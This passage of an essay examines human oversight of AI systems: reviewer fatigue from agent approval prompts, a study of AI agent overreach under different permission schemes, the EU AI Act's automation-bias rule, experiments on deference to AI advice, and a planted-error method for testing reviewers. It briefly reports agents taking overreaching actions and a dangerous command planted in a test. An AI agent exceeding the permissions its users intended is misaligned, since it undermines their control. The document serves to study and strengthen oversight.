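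Asking about fewer actions can also be safer than asking about all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers 500. The reviewer of the second system is worn out long before the dangerous action appears, even though that system seems more cautious. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough comparison. If reviewers stop 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that, a reviewer who gets 500 prompts a day will stop a dangerous action placed randomly among them about 6% of the time. A reviewer who gets five prompts will do better if those five include the dangerous action at least a little over a third of the time.

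An automated check could select which actions a person reviews. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a check that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about five actions in every 1,000. About four of the five would still be false alarms because dangerous actions are so rare, but a person can read five prompts properly.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising an AI agent. Its 113 participants oversaw a simulated day of the agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. As Salerno and colleagues summarise the results, the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. The rules could refer a decision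 back to the user, who then faced the same kind of prompt as before.

The prompts could be more informative. Salerno and colleagues recommend that they show whether an action can be undone and distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user wanted it to do. They also suggest letting users reject a whole approach, not just one command, so that the agent doesn't propose a variation of the same command.

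When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the answers were from respondents who wanted agents' actions to be limited, visible or reversible. Of these, reversibility probably reduces the number of prompts the most. Auto mode already lets an agent edit files inside a project without any check, because version control can restore the old version. If an organisation makes more actions reversible, for example by having agents work on a copy of a database, a person has to approve fewer of them.

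## The EU AI Act's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems classed as high-risk, and it mentions automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias and left out others, such as the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

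### What Article 14 requires

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, asylum or law enforcement. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Patriot or Maven.

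The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in the necessary measures or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, what to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
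- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the work.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Like Hawaii's rule on missile alerts, this helps only if the second person actually checks. EU or national law can waive the requirement if it considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

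None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reports that they will apply to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 as the end of the main roll-out.

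### Why the duty is hard to enforce

The provider controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness and whether staff have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer has much more influence over these. Yet the Act makes only the provider responsible for awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty, since an overseer who knows nothing about automation bias hardly has the necessary training. This is a sensible reading, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

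Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 merely by adding a notice that users may over-rely on the system. The article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know whether its notice works without checking. They also warn that a provider could protect itself by having the system constantly warn that its output may be wrong. Overseers might then reject good advice, harming the deployer and the people whose cases they decide.

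Proving a breach would be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval does not establish automation bias, because a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake. Re-creating the work as an experiment after something went wrong would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest they were paying attention.

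Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, although the provider promised that no group's rate would fall below 80% of the highest group's. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. If the overseer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the machine or used their own judgement.

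### Whether awareness helps

This effort is worthwhile only if awareness changes what people do. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of imaginary tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, they saw advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for ten of these samples, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without advice.

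The first experiment had 175 students, and the others had 198 and 243 people recruited online. The table shows how often they misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What participants read beforehand | With the AI's advice | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
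| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made no significant difference to people using the AI in the third. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. People who never had the AI had an error rate of only 4%, so the warning prevented less than a third of the errors added by the bad advice.

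Vicente and Matute also draw two conclusions that their data support only weakly. They recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, and they conclude from this that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes later. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

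Lack of awareness was not the main problem. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, and on average they estimated its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong, which they could have judged by looking at the colours.

Article 14 concerns a slightly different matter, people's awareness of their own tendency to over-rely. In the closest test, Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors reduced commission errors, but only telling students that they must check did not. Teaching people how they go wrong may work better than telling them that the machine can fail, though students who had the lesson still made many errors.

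### Teachers who doubted the AI and followed it anyway

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In half the cases four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the others only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers were randomly told either that the suggestion came from a colleague or that it came from an AI system, and then gave their own grade.

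| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair grade, AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as the AI's rather than a colleague's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error that remained with a colleague's suggestion. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

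The label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade also ended up well over a point from the fair one, even with the right answers marked in front of them. Some may have had their own ideas about how many points an answer deserved, but many were probably drawn towards the number they had seen. Someone who learned to distrust only machines could still be swayed by a colleague's suggestion.

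Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems competent. This fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, because they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done.

The two studies have conflicting results on the effect of scepticism. Vicente and Matute's warnings were meant to make people more sceptical, and the general warning seemed to make them more careful in one of its two tests. The Greek teachers were already sceptical, yet they deferred more to the AI's harsh grades than to a colleague's. The direction of the error mattered for the teachers, but Vicente and Matute found no reliable difference between false alarms and missed disease.

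The tasks may explain some of this, since a person who sorts 60 samples has time to learn where the AI fails, while the teachers saw a single grade. Goulas and colleagues did not test a warning, so their experiment cannot show that a warning would have failed. Megalokonomou nevertheless said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Vicente and Matute's third experiment supports that claim better than the grading study does.

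Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them. A warning about over-reliance could make such doctors perform worse. Warnings are easy to add and probably help a little where people trust a system too much, but a regulator should not treat a warning as evidence that the overseer will catch errors.

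### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Green argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies nevertheless make a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

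The claim about ability is too strong if it means that oversight never works. People do catch some errors, and even in Anthropic's experiment some testers stopped the planted command. But Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that organisations take credit for a safeguard without knowing how well it works.

Under the AI Act, a system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category if its provider judges, without prior approval from a regulator, that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. Expected human review can therefore help to exempt a system from the article that is supposed to make such review effective.

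Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan or a school place may want to tell a person what is missing from their file, and that person should be able to change the decision and answer for it. The Greek teachers gave examples of facts a grading system might not have, such as a student's long illness, abuse at home, or a family's intention to marry off their daughter at 12 if she had to repeat a year. On this view, a human decision-maker has value even if they are no better than the machine at spotting its mistakes.

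This is a good reason to have someone who hears complaints and has the time to investigate them and the power to act. Reviewing complaints is very different from approving hundreds of outputs a day, because the reviewer knows from the complaint where to look. But it does not catch errors that nobody complains about, and people often do not know enough about a decision to challenge it. Blaming an overseer who could not have prevented the error is also not real accountability. The reply therefore justifies keeping people involved, but Green is right that their involvement should not count as protection against errors until someone has tested it.

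In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

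Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

### What organisations could measure

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The guidance, which does not interpret the law, defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An organisation can measure that effect, but it can only ask people about their awareness. The EDPS also considers operators' knowledge of a system's limits insufficient, and wants safeguards that stop the system from working outside those limits.

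Overseers need to know what counts as an error before anyone can test whether they catch it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and had no shared standard. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. The tutors valued new interface features that let them discuss cases with each other and choose which conversations to review. But they remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything, and the researchers used it to adjust the assistant only once.

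The study included only eight tutors, too few to show how common these problems are, and it did not measure how many errors they missed. It still suggests that better screens can help an organisation's reviewers apply a standard, but only once someone in charge has set one.

Four measures would together give a fair picture of whether oversight works:

| Measure | What an organisation can learn from it | Main weakness |
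|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors overseers catch | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Override rates, counted separately for right and wrong outputs | Whether overseers can tell good advice from bad | Someone must establish the right answer for a sample of cases |
| Time per decision | Whether overseers had time for a useful check | People can look at evidence without taking it in |
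| Authority to stop | Whether an overseer can halt the system, and how quickly | A drill lacks the pressure of a real decision |

Authority is the easiest to overlook because it can exist only on paper. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the UK exams regulator used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Operators who have the power may not use it because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. A company could test its overseers' authority by asking one, without notice, to halt the system, and by checking what happened to staff who had halted it before.

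### A planted-error test

Suppose an AI system screens job applications and 20 reviewers each check 50 of its rejections a day. Their employer wants to know, to within ten percentage points, what share of wrongful rejections the reviewers catch. The employer invents applicants who plainly meet the job requirements, marks them as rejected and mixes them in with the real rejections. It plants only one case in 100, because frequent errors would make reviewers unusually alert.

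If every planted error were independent of the others, the number needed would be

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The employer doesn't know p, so it assumes 50%, which gives the largest answer, about 96.

The errors are not independent, though, because a careless reviewer will miss several and a careful one very few. To allow for this, the employer multiplies n by

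1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of planted errors per reviewer and ρ is how strongly one reviewer's results resemble each other. If ρ is 0.1, which is a guess to correct after the first round, nine errors per reviewer are enough. The formula then requires 173, and 20 reviewers with nine each provide 180. At one case in 100, the test takes 18,000 decisions, or 18 working days. With only 20 planted errors in total, the margin could be 22 points or more.

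If the reviewers catch 126 of the 180, or 70%, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If the system wrongly rejects 2,500 real applicants a year, the reviewers will miss about 750 of those errors, and probably more, since real mistakes tend to be less obvious than invented ones.

A catch rate of 70% doesn't prove automation bias, because some applications may be hard to judge. The employer should also give the reviewers 180 similar applications without the AI's recommendation. If they accept 95% of those, seeing the recommendation has lowered the acceptance rate by about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ten. The employer should also check how often reviewers overturn correct rejections, since a reviewer who overturned every rejection would catch every planted error.

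Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but expect lawmakers to find it too costly to require everywhere. In this example the planted cases take up only 1% of the reviewers' time, although someone has to write convincing applications. The results would also help divide responsibility. If reviewers at many companies missed the same errors, the likely cause would be the provider's interface, but if those at one company did much worse than the rest, it would be that company's workload or training.

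Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and should be told at once when they miss an error. Nine cases are too few to judge an individual, because someone who catches six of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 88%. The employer should decide beforehand what result would make it reduce the workload, change the interface or stop using the system. The test works only where people agree on the right answer, so it could not show whether inviting three women and four men was fair.

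Companies have a reason to avoid such tests. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proof of automation bias could count as evidence of a breach, and a poor test result would come close to that proof. A warning on the screen creates no such record. Regulators could change this incentive by asking every deployer for its catch rate and treating a missing figure as more serious than a low one that the company is working to improve.
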